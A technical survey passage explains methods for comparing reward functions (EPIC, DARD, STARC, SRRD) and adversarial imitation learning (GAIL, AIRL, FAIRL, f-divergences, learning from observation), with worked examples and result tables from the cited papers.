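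These harmless differences are one reason nobody can recover a unique reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations in 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and one that is zero everywhere fits them all, because every policy is optimal for it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that some of this ambiguity remains even with infinite data, and work out how much remains when the data are demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Potential shaping makes no difference to an optimiser, but the choice between A, B, C and A, C, B does.

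### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes shaping from each reward function, and then measures how well the two results correlate. The first step, canonicalisation, replaces R by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here S and S′ are drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a random action. A high potential at s lowers the reward for every step out of s, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels Φ(s). Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels Φ(s′), and the last term removes any constant.

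The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions (steps from s to s′ by action a), called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect positive correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation. Rescaling either reward doesn't change the distance.

A small example shows what canonicalisation achieves. An agent is either at home or outside, and at each step it chooses where to be next. The discount factor is 0.5, and the coverage distribution weights the four possible steps equally. The "Home" reward gives 1 for every step that ends at home. "Shaped" adds potential shaping to "Home", with a potential of 4 at home and 0 outside. "Arrival" gives 1 only for coming home from outside.

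| Step | Home | Shaped | Arrival | Home and Shaped, canonical | Arrival, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| go home | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| leave home | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| stay at home | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

We can check the "go home" entry under Shaped by hand. The average Shaped reward is 1.5 for steps that start outside, −2.5 for steps that start at home, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5, the same as under Home.

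Under both Home and Shaped, it is best to go home and stay there, even though Shaped gives a penalty of 1 for every step spent at home. Under Arrival, it is best to keep leaving home in order to come back. Yet Arrival differs from Home in only one entry, by 1, while Shaped differs in three, by up to 4. Plain correlation barely separates the two, with Pearson distances from Home of 0.45 for Shaped and 0.46 for Arrival. After canonicalisation, the distances are 0 for Shaped and 0.53 for Arrival.

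EPIC also detects differences that have no effect in the environment being tested. In a 3 by 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that favour the same route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the second favours a route that incurs a penalty of 1 but stays away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. Watching trained agents in the grid without slipping would reveal no difference, but the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

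### The regret bound

Regret is the return lost, under the true reward, by following some other policy instead of the best one. Gleave and colleagues prove that if π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of following π_B is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. K limits a density ratio: at no time may either optimal policy make a transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the coverage leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K works and the guarantee is gone. For continuous spaces, a version for smooth rewards replaces K with a Wasserstein distance between the coverage distribution and the policies' transitions. Reward comparison thus depends on distances between occupancies after all.

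The bound is very loose. In the two-room example, K is 4 and ‖R_A‖ is 2 (counting each combination of state, action and next state), so the bound on the regret of using Arrival instead of Home is about 135. The best possible return under Home is 2, and the real regret is 1.33 for an agent that starts at home and 0.67 for one that starts outside. The theorem does establish that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, in any environment that the coverage distribution covers. The reverse doesn't hold, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies get the same return and regret is always zero. No distance between reward functions can therefore give a lower bound on regret in every environment.

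### The maze test

To find out whether the distance predicts anything in practice, Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. A second version of the maze has the wall in a different place, so a policy trained in the first runs straight into it. Copying an expert's behaviour from the first maze would be useless in the second, but the right reward function is the same in both.

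They learned four reward functions from artificial data based on the true reward. One came from regression on labelled rewards and one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function together with a policy that imitates the expert. One AIRL reward could depend only on states, the other on states and actions. They also wrote a sixth function, Mirage, to make the measures fail. It equals the true reward except near a "mirage" state far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

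"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also introduces two simpler measures to compare with EPIC. Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total rewards that two functions give to the same episodes. It works if all episodes start in the same state. If they don't, the −Φ(s₀) that shaping adds to the total reward varies between episodes, so shaping can push the distance to almost any value. Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) uses gradient descent to search for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward closest to the other. In a simpler task, EPIC estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards, which should be 0, at less than 0.001. NPEC estimated it at 0.58 and ERC at 0.56.

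The maze results below use three coverage distributions for EPIC: a policy that moves at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. NPEC and ERC use the mixture. The last two columns give the true return, averaged over nine runs, of policies trained from scratch on each reward in each maze.

| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | NPEC | ERC | Return, training maze | Return, altered maze |
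|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.002 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.020 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.488 | 0.240 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 1.039 | 0.964 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
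| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.597 | 0.166 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance in the training maze goes with a high return in both mazes, including the one not used to compute the distances. EPIC ranks the four in the same order under all three coverage distributions. NPEC is less stable. Under random coverage, its distance for the state-only AIRL reward is 96 times its distance for the preference reward, but only twice as large under expert coverage.

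Still, the test has only four rewards, and they fall into two groups, good and bad. Within the good group, distance from the true reward doesn't always predict which policies do better. The preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, but it gives better policies in the altered maze. Its policies there even beat those trained on the true reward, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. That can only come from how the training went, and comparing rewards directly avoids confusing the effects of training with the quality of the reward.

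The AIRL rows matter most for the choice between comparing rewards and comparing behaviour. The imitating policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on the same rewards scored about −27 and −31. Each reward must have been reasonable on the transitions its imitator made and badly wrong on others. Comparing behaviour would have correctly shown that the imitators performed well, but this wouldn't have been evidence that the rewards were sound.

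EPIC is also fairly fast. For 25 comparisons in the simpler task, it took just under two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds. Training policies took over four hours, and NPEC took over eight.

### Steps that cannot happen

Canonicalisation averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so it needs the reward for jumping from any state to any other. In a real environment, most such jumps are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such steps, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

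The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the agent could reach. It averages over transitions from s and from s′ to their possible successors. Shaping still cancels out. One term pairs states that may not follow one another, but those states are close together.

To isolate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returns random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers towards a goal between moving obstacles, this function's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. They then compared learned rewards in both Bouncing Balls and Reacher, a simulated robot arm, using transitions produced by random actions.

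| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, DARD ranks the two rewards in the right order and EPIC does not. But the difference under DARD is only 0.014, even though one policy earns less than half as much as the other.

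DARD does badly in PointMaze itself. Time steps there are so short that all the reachable next states have almost the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward outweigh the real differences. With the expert's transitions, the distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.48 under DARD and 0.03 under EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.05. Unlike EPIC's comparisons, DARD's depend on the environment's dynamics, so they may no longer hold when the dynamics change.

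### STARC and the worst case

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that neither measure gives a useful guarantee about regret. EPIC's bound on regret grows with the size of the reward function's entries, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same reward. Suppose two reward functions assign the same enormous values to impossible transitions and exactly opposite values to possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the EPIC distance between the two functions can be arbitrarily close to 0, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where transitions that are impossible now may become possible in a later environment, but it is a poor guide when the environment will stay the same.

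DARD was introduced without a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle, and two reward functions give zero reward for every transition in the cycle but differ on transitions that never occur. Every policy gets zero reward under both functions, so they rank all policies the same, but their DARD distance is positive.

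STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances with three steps: canonicalise, divide by the size of the result, and measure the distance. One canonicalisation is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is a next state drawn from the real environment and V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as a random one, expects from s onwards. Using V as a potential cancels any shaping. Averaging over S′ removes another harmless difference, because only the expected reward of an action affects return. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails is worth the same as 5 for either.

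With J₁ and J₂ for the returns under R₁ and R₂, the upper bound covers any two policies for which R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is what someone with reward R₁ loses when optimising for R₂ moves the agent from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. A matching lower bound guarantees that some such pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). U and L are positive constants for a given environment. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the STARC distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

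The reason is easiest to see with occupancy measures. Return is linear in occupancy, so each reward function corresponds to a direction across the set of achievable occupancy measures, and its best policy is the one whose occupancy measure lies furthest in that direction. The larger the angle between two directions within that set, the more return a policy optimised for one reward can lose under the other. Every STARC distance matches this angle up to constant factors. Reward comparison therefore measures angles between directions in the same space where behaviour comparison measures distances between points.

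In random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues computed distances and regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built most like them, a modest improvement. Distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was estimated at 0.90 but should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is right, but an estimate of 0.90 on its own would not suggest that the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward.

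### Sparse data and human rankings

All these methods need rewards for many transitions, but the available data often include only a few. In a 10 by 10 grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured how missing transitions affect EPIC. They took a reward function with eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and canonicalised one entry each time. The canonicalised value was always the same when every transition was present, but its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

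Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds terms to the canonicalisation so that shaping cancels using mostly the kinds of transition found in the data. They tested it by using a reward function's nearest neighbours, among reward functions of known origin, to identify which of several agents it came from. When the rewards came from the score in the strategy game StarCraft II, accuracy was 67% with EPIC, 70% with DARD and 77% with SRRD. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, though often by only a few points.

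Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't test STARC, because they object to the amount of computation it needs. Computing V means evaluating a policy, an iterative process that can take as much computation as learning one. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computation, and also to avoid errors caused by an optimiser failing to find a good policy. The objection is fair in large environments, where V needs its own neural network. But STARC still avoids those errors, because the policy it evaluates is fixed and may be random.

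EPIC and its successors still need a true reward function to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with a person's ranking of behaviours. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of behaviours that the person has ranked and checks whether the reward function ranks each pair the same way. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. (With ties, it is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b.)

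Their example is a car that can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0), crash (−50), or drive in a way that ends in a crash one time in ten. The last option has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. People and the reward function agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It is fairly high because it counts every disagreement equally, even though this one decides whether the car takes a 10% risk of crashing.

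Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 practitioners, who had to pick the better of two reward functions for a small grid task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The expert ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure rather than from a person, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when human rankings are inconsistent. The study also didn't measure how long an expert would need to produce the ranking.

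### Low error, high regret

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all require both reward functions in a form that a computer can evaluate. Gleave and colleagues concede that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest clustering reward functions learned by different methods, reasoning that several methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. That helps only if the methods make independent mistakes, and methods trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

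Even when both reward functions are known, a small average difference between them can hide a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues point out that testing a learned reward on held-out data shows only that it is accurate on that data's distribution, and optimising the reward changes the distribution. For example, an agent might be able to go to any of 1,000 places and stay there. The true reward is 1 everywhere except in one bad place, where it is 0. The learned reward is correct except that it gives the bad place a 2. The average error over all the places is only 0.002, but an agent trained on the learned reward goes to the bad place and stays there, getting no true reward. With a million places, the average error would be 0.000002 and the outcome would be the same. Optimisation leads the agent to wherever the learned reward is highest, which is likely to be a place where it is overestimated.

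Mirage shows the same failure in an experiment. With the expert's transitions as coverage, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no larger than the estimation error when the true reward was compared with itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The regret bound still holds because K is enormous here: a policy that heads for the mirage makes transitions that the expert almost never makes. Coverage from a mixture of random and expert moves did reveal the problem, giving a distance of 0.397, because the mixture got around the wall and then wandered. But Gleave and colleagues had put the mirage there themselves and knew where the coverage had to reach. Someone checking an unfamiliar reward function doesn't know where its errors are. Comparing behaviour would reveal the problem with Mirage without that knowledge, since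 an agent drawn to the mirage spends its time where the expert never goes, but someone must first train the agent and let it run.

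## Generative adversarial imitation: matching an expert through f-divergences

Imitation learning can use the distance between an agent's behaviour and an expert's as a training objective. The agent runs, a program measures the distance, and the agent changes its policy to reduce it. The expert does not have to supply a reward function, though early methods still tried to infer one.

### Matching average features

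*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its lane, with unknown weights. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then trains an optimal policy for those weights and repeats both steps. The resulting policy does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward.

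This is possible because the average of a weighted sum of features depends only on the features' averages. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) state that if the differences between two policies' feature averages add up to at most ε, and no weight is larger than 1 in size, then the policies' average rewards differ by at most ε. Ho and Ermon show that if the weights form a vector of length at most 1, the largest possible gap in average reward is the Euclidean distance between the two policies' feature averages. Apprenticeship learning therefore minimises an MMD with a short list of hand-written features.

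Comparing agents on a short list of features can miss large differences in behaviour. Suppose the features are "driving fast" and "being in the right lane". The expert spends half its time driving fast in the left lane and half driving slowly in the right lane, while the agent spends half its time driving slowly in the left lane and half driving fast in the right. Both average 0.5 on each feature, so they earn the same average reward under every weighted sum of the two, even though they never drive at the same speed in the same lane. A reward that penalises driving fast in the right lane would separate them.

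### From inferring a reward to matching an occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon asked what happens if the reward can be any function at all. They started from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the expert does well and all other policies do badly. Written with rewards (their paper uses costs, which are negative rewards), the problem is to find

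min over R of { max over π of [ H(π) + Σ μ R ] − Σ μᴱ R }.

Here H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The usual next step is to train a policy on the inferred R. Ho and Ermon show which policy would result, without inferring R or training on it.

Since policies and occupancy measures match one to one, the search over π can become a search over μ, and the expression inside the braces becomes H + Σ (μ − μᴱ) R. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex and the entropy is strictly concave, so the order of the searches over μ and R can be swapped. For a fixed μ, we can then look for the R that minimises the expression. If μ exceeds μᴱ at any pair, making the reward there more and more negative drives the expression towards minus infinity, and making it more and more positive does the same wherever μ falls short. The minimum is therefore finite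 only when μ = μᴱ, so inferring a reward and then optimising it gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

The entropy term gives every reward function, even one that is zero everywhere, a single best policy, so training on the inferred reward leads to the policy that matches the expert.

Exact matching is a bad goal when the expert is known only from recordings. Most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and a learner that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore add a term ψ(R) that penalises some inferred reward functions more than others. The learner then minimises a distance, determined by ψ, between its state-action distribution and the expert's, minus the entropy of its policy.

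| Charge on the inferred reward | Distance that the learner minimises |
|---|---|
| none | zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise |
| none inside a chosen class, infinite outside it | largest gap in average reward over the class |
| small if the expert's own pairs earn high rewards, large if they earn almost nothing | Jensen-Shannon divergence |

The second row includes apprenticeship learning. The third is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which allows any positive reward function.

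### The discriminator and the training loop

Nobody can calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence directly, because neither occupancy measure is available as a formula. GAIL estimates it with a discriminator D(s, a), which outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The discriminator's score is

V = Σ μᴱ ln D + Σ μ ln(1 − D).

The best possible discriminator is D = μᴱ/(μᴱ + μ), and its score V gives the divergence JS = ln 2 + V/2. The density ratio μᴱ/μ is D/(1 − D). For the expert and agent X on the line of positions described earlier, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 at position 0, where both spend 90% of their time, 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. Its score is 1.8 ln 0.5, or about −1.248, which gives a divergence of 0.069, as the direct calculation did. A worse discriminator has a lower score and gives a smaller estimate, so an agent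 can seem close to the expert merely because the discriminator is weak.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The learner first runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs. It then updates the discriminator slightly to better distinguish these pairs from the expert's. Next, it takes one reinforcement learning step using −ln(1 − D) as the reward, with a limit on how much the policy can change. Pairs that look like the expert's get a higher reward, so the policy shifts towards them.

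The reward changes in every round. If the learner ever matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so every action gets the same reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) accordingly notes that GAIL does not recover the expert's reward function. The final discriminator would be useless for training a new agent in an altered maze.

### Returns from a few demonstrations

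Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded a few of its runs, and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each. They compared several methods, including behavioural cloning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state and never runs the learner during training. The table shows average returns for six of the tasks, using the smallest set of recordings for each. HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that learn to run or walk.

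| Task and recorded runs | Expert | Cloning | Average features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker, 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 |

With about 200 recorded state-action pairs, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Ant, matching average features produced a policy that did far worse than random actions, which score −70. But GAIL did worse than random on Reacher, where random actions score −43. Cloning still outperformed it there with 18 recordings, perhaps because a short reaching movement leaves little time for errors to build up.

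GAIL needs few demonstrations but many training steps in the environment. It took 25 million steps on HalfCheetah (500 rounds of 50,000) and 75 million on Humanoid. Its reward is never negative, so a longer run collects more of it. This may have helped the learner on tasks where a fall ends the run, regardless of what the expert did.

### Cloning, GAIL and AIRL in one family

Two papers from 2019 describe these methods as minimising different divergences between the same two distributions. The forward KL divergence runs from expert to learner, and the reverse, Σ μ ln(μ/μᴱ), runs from learner to expert. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that AIRL, which learned two of the rewards in the maze test, minimises the reverse KL divergence. It also introduces a forward version, FAIRL, which changes only the reward that the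 learner computes from the discriminator.

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | forward KL between action choices, in the expert's states |
| DAgger | forward KL between action choices, in states that earlier versions of the learner visited |
| FAIRL | forward KL between occupancy measures |
| AIRL | reverse KL between occupancy measures |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon between occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus |

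(Descriptions of GAIL vary. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give its objective as the reverse KL divergence, while *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives Jensen-Shannon, as Ho and Ermon do.)

Cloning and FAIRL both use the forward KL divergence, so the difference between them is easy to isolate. The KL divergence between occupancy measures splits into two parts:

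Σ μᴱ(s, a) ln[μᴱ(s, a)/μ(s, a)] = Σ μᴱ(s) ln[μᴱ(s)/μ(s)] + Σ μᴱ(s, a) ln[πᴱ(a | s)/π(a | s)].

The last sum is the cloning objective, which compares actions, and the sum before it compares visited states. In the earlier example of the inescapable trap, the learner makes one fatal mistake with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps. The action sum is about 0.001 and the state sum is about 0.104, roughly a hundred times as large.

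*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) places cloning in the family differently, as minimising the forward KL divergence between distributions over whole runs. The two accounts are compatible because the environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio between a run's probabilities under the two policies, leaving only the action probabilities. The divergence between runs is therefore the cloning loss multiplied by the length of the run, here 100 × 0.001, or about 0.1. Ke and colleagues prove that this divergence is never smaller than the divergence between occupancy measures. Perfect cloning would thus match states as well, but a small cloning loss guarantees little when runs are long.

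To test whether matching states explains the advantage over cloning, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained on 4, 16 and 32 recorded runs, keeping every twentieth step. These are the average returns over three training runs for each method:

| Task | Cloning, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 872 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 82 | 147 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 6,978 |
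| Walker | 1,804 | 726 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 2,253 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 3,460 |

FAIRL does about as well as AIRL and far better than cloning, so the direction of the KL divergence can't be what makes cloning fail. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that matching states explains the difference. But FAIRL also practised in the environment, and cloning did not. The effects of state matching and practice are hard to separate, because a learner can't find out which states it visits without acting in the environment or having a model of it. DAgger, which was designed to fix cloning's problem with unfamiliar states, also did well, but it had much more help from the expert, which labelled 8,000 new states after each of 200 rounds, or 1.6 million in all.

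Comparing actions in the learner's own states, as DAgger does, also has a weakness, because the learner can match the expert's actions in almost every state it visits and still visit states the expert never would. Ke and colleagues describe a racing car that leaves the track immediately and then does exactly what the expert would do off the track.

### When the learner cannot copy every mode

If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that policy minimises all of these divergences. They lead to different policies only when the learner cannot represent it exactly. Ke and colleagues give the example of an expert who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, which gives the expert's behaviour two modes, or separate peaks. A learner whose steering follows a single bell curve can cover one peak, or it can centre the curve between them and often hit the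 tree.

The forward KL divergence averages over what the expert does, so it heavily penalises the learner for leaving out any of it. The learner therefore tends to spread over all the expert's modes and whatever lies between them, which is called mode-covering. The reverse KL divergence averages over what the learner does, so it penalises anything the expert would not do, and the learner tends to pick one mode and ignore the rest (mode-seeking).

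Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem with one state and three actions, which correspond to going left of the tree, right of it, or straight into it. The expert goes left or right with equal probability and never straight. The learner must either always choose the same side or use a mixture that goes left 28% of the time, right 28% and straight 44%.

| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
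|---|---|---|---|
| Always one side | infinite | 0.69 | 0.216 |
| Mixture | 0.58 | infinite | 0.184 |

Only the reverse KL divergence favours the policy that never crashes. Jensen-Shannon, which GAIL minimises, favours the mixture as long as it hits the tree less than half the time. Ke and colleagues found a similar result in a 3 by 3 grid with an undesirable central cell. The expert sometimes went round one side of the cell and sometimes the other, and they calculated the exact divergence for every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL went round one side, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went between the expert's two routes.

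Reverse KL is the safer choice here because either side is fine on its own, but it is a poor choice if the expert's rare behaviour matters. Suppose an expert driver spends 1% of its time checking for pedestrians, and an agent never checks but otherwise divides its time in the same proportions. The reverse KL divergence is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, while the forward KL divergence is infinite.

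The evidence from larger tasks is thin. Ke and colleagues compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots, and reverse KL reached higher returns on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and similar returns on the other three. But their experts had only one mode, and both methods were so slow that the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2. Ghasemipour and colleagues also used experts with one mode, and found that either direction of KL could outperform the other with enough tuning.

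### Behaviour that does not overlap

When the learner and the expert have no state-action pairs in common, the Jensen-Shannon divergence saturates at ln 2 and both KL divergences are infinite. The best discriminator then classifies every pair correctly. Moving the learner slightly closer to the expert changes none of this, so the exact divergence doesn't indicate how the learner could improve.

In continuous environments, two recordings of a robot almost never contain exactly the same joint angles. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the recorded points is therefore ln 2, its maximum, even if the same expert made both recordings, so it can't distinguish a good imitator from a bad one. The discriminator can help compare them only because it treats nearby points alike. How it does so depends on the network and its training, since the f-divergence doesn't specify this.

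KL estimates can also be too small. Ke and colleagues point out that an average over the learner's samples leaves out any place the learner doesn't visit, so the estimate can stay finite when the true divergence is infinite. In their small test problems, the estimates of forward KL and Jensen-Shannon tended to be too low. They add that no finite sample can establish where the two supports overlap, so without further assumptions the only safe upper bound on reverse KL is infinity.

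Practical algorithms avoid this by altering the divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues limit the logarithm of the density ratio to between −10 and 10, so their estimate of the reverse KL divergence cannot exceed 10. They also penalise the discriminator for changing too sharply between nearby points, and believe that these measures, with careful tuning, made training work. Ke and colleagues suggest adding noise to the expert's and the learner's data so that the distributions overlap.

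Discriminators are still hard to train despite these repairs. In their 2025 survey, Burnwal and colleagues describe them as unstable and sensitive to settings. A recent method gets steadier rewards by using a diffusion model as the discriminator. Other methods replace the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which does not saturate.

### Matching states without actions

A video of an expert shows its movements but usually not the commands it sends to its muscles or motors. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that adversarial training also works with states alone, and even without an expert. They defined a target distribution in a few lines of code and trained a simulated arm to match it by tracing a wave on an imaginary cylinder. In a footnote, they warn that matching states is not imitation learning, because two policies can visit the same states equally often and still choose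 different actions.

Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert that moves clockwise round a circle and an imitator that moves anticlockwise. Suppose the circle consists of four rooms, each run begins in a random room, and the two actions are "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". Both agents spend a quarter of their time in each room, so every distance between their state occupancies is zero. But they never take the same action, so the total variation distance between their state-action occupancies is 1, the maximum.

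If every run starts in the same room, the state occupancies differ slightly, because discounting weights early visits more heavily. With γ = 0.9, the total variation distance between them is 0.05, and with γ = 0.99 it is 0.005. An evaluator could easily mistake a difference that small for noise.

One solution is to compare transitions, meaning pairs of successive states. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) introduced a version of GAIL whose discriminator does this. This discriminator would tell the two agents apart, since one moves from room 1 to room 2 and the other from room 2 to room 1.

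Transitions still leave out the choice between actions that have the same visible result. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, identify exactly what is missing. For the reverse KL divergence, and with the same environment for both agents,

state-action divergence = transition divergence + inverse dynamics disagreement.

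The last term compares the probabilities of each action given the state before and the state after it. It is zero if only one action could have caused each transition. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that the term approaches zero in deterministic robot tasks and in those with bounded randomness. This makes sense for a robot arm, because different motor commands usually produce different movements. But suppose an agent can get a document by asking for it or by threatening its owner, and the state records only whether the agent has the document. Both actions produce the same transition, so a perfect match of transitions can't show which one the agent chose.

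Leaving out actions can still be the right choice when the expert and the learner have different bodies. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot with a low top speed cannot reproduce the transitions of a faster one. It may be able to visit the same places in similar proportions, so comparing states can be useful where comparing actions or transitions is not.

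## Primal Wasserstein imitation: matching by distance between states

A Wasserstein distance keeps shrinking as an imitator approaches an expert, even while the two have no state in common, so it can guide the imitator where an f-divergence would saturate. But it gives only one number for a whole run, and a learner makes faster progress with a reward at every step. The transport plan that moves the agent's probability onto the expert's over the shortest total distance depends on every state the agent visits, so it can't be computed until the run ends. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) obtain a reward at every step by using a slightly worse plan that a program can build during the run. The method, PWIL, is "primal" because it uses the direct definition of the distance, in terms of moving probability, rather than the equivalent definition in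 terms of reward functions.

### Moving earth as it arrives

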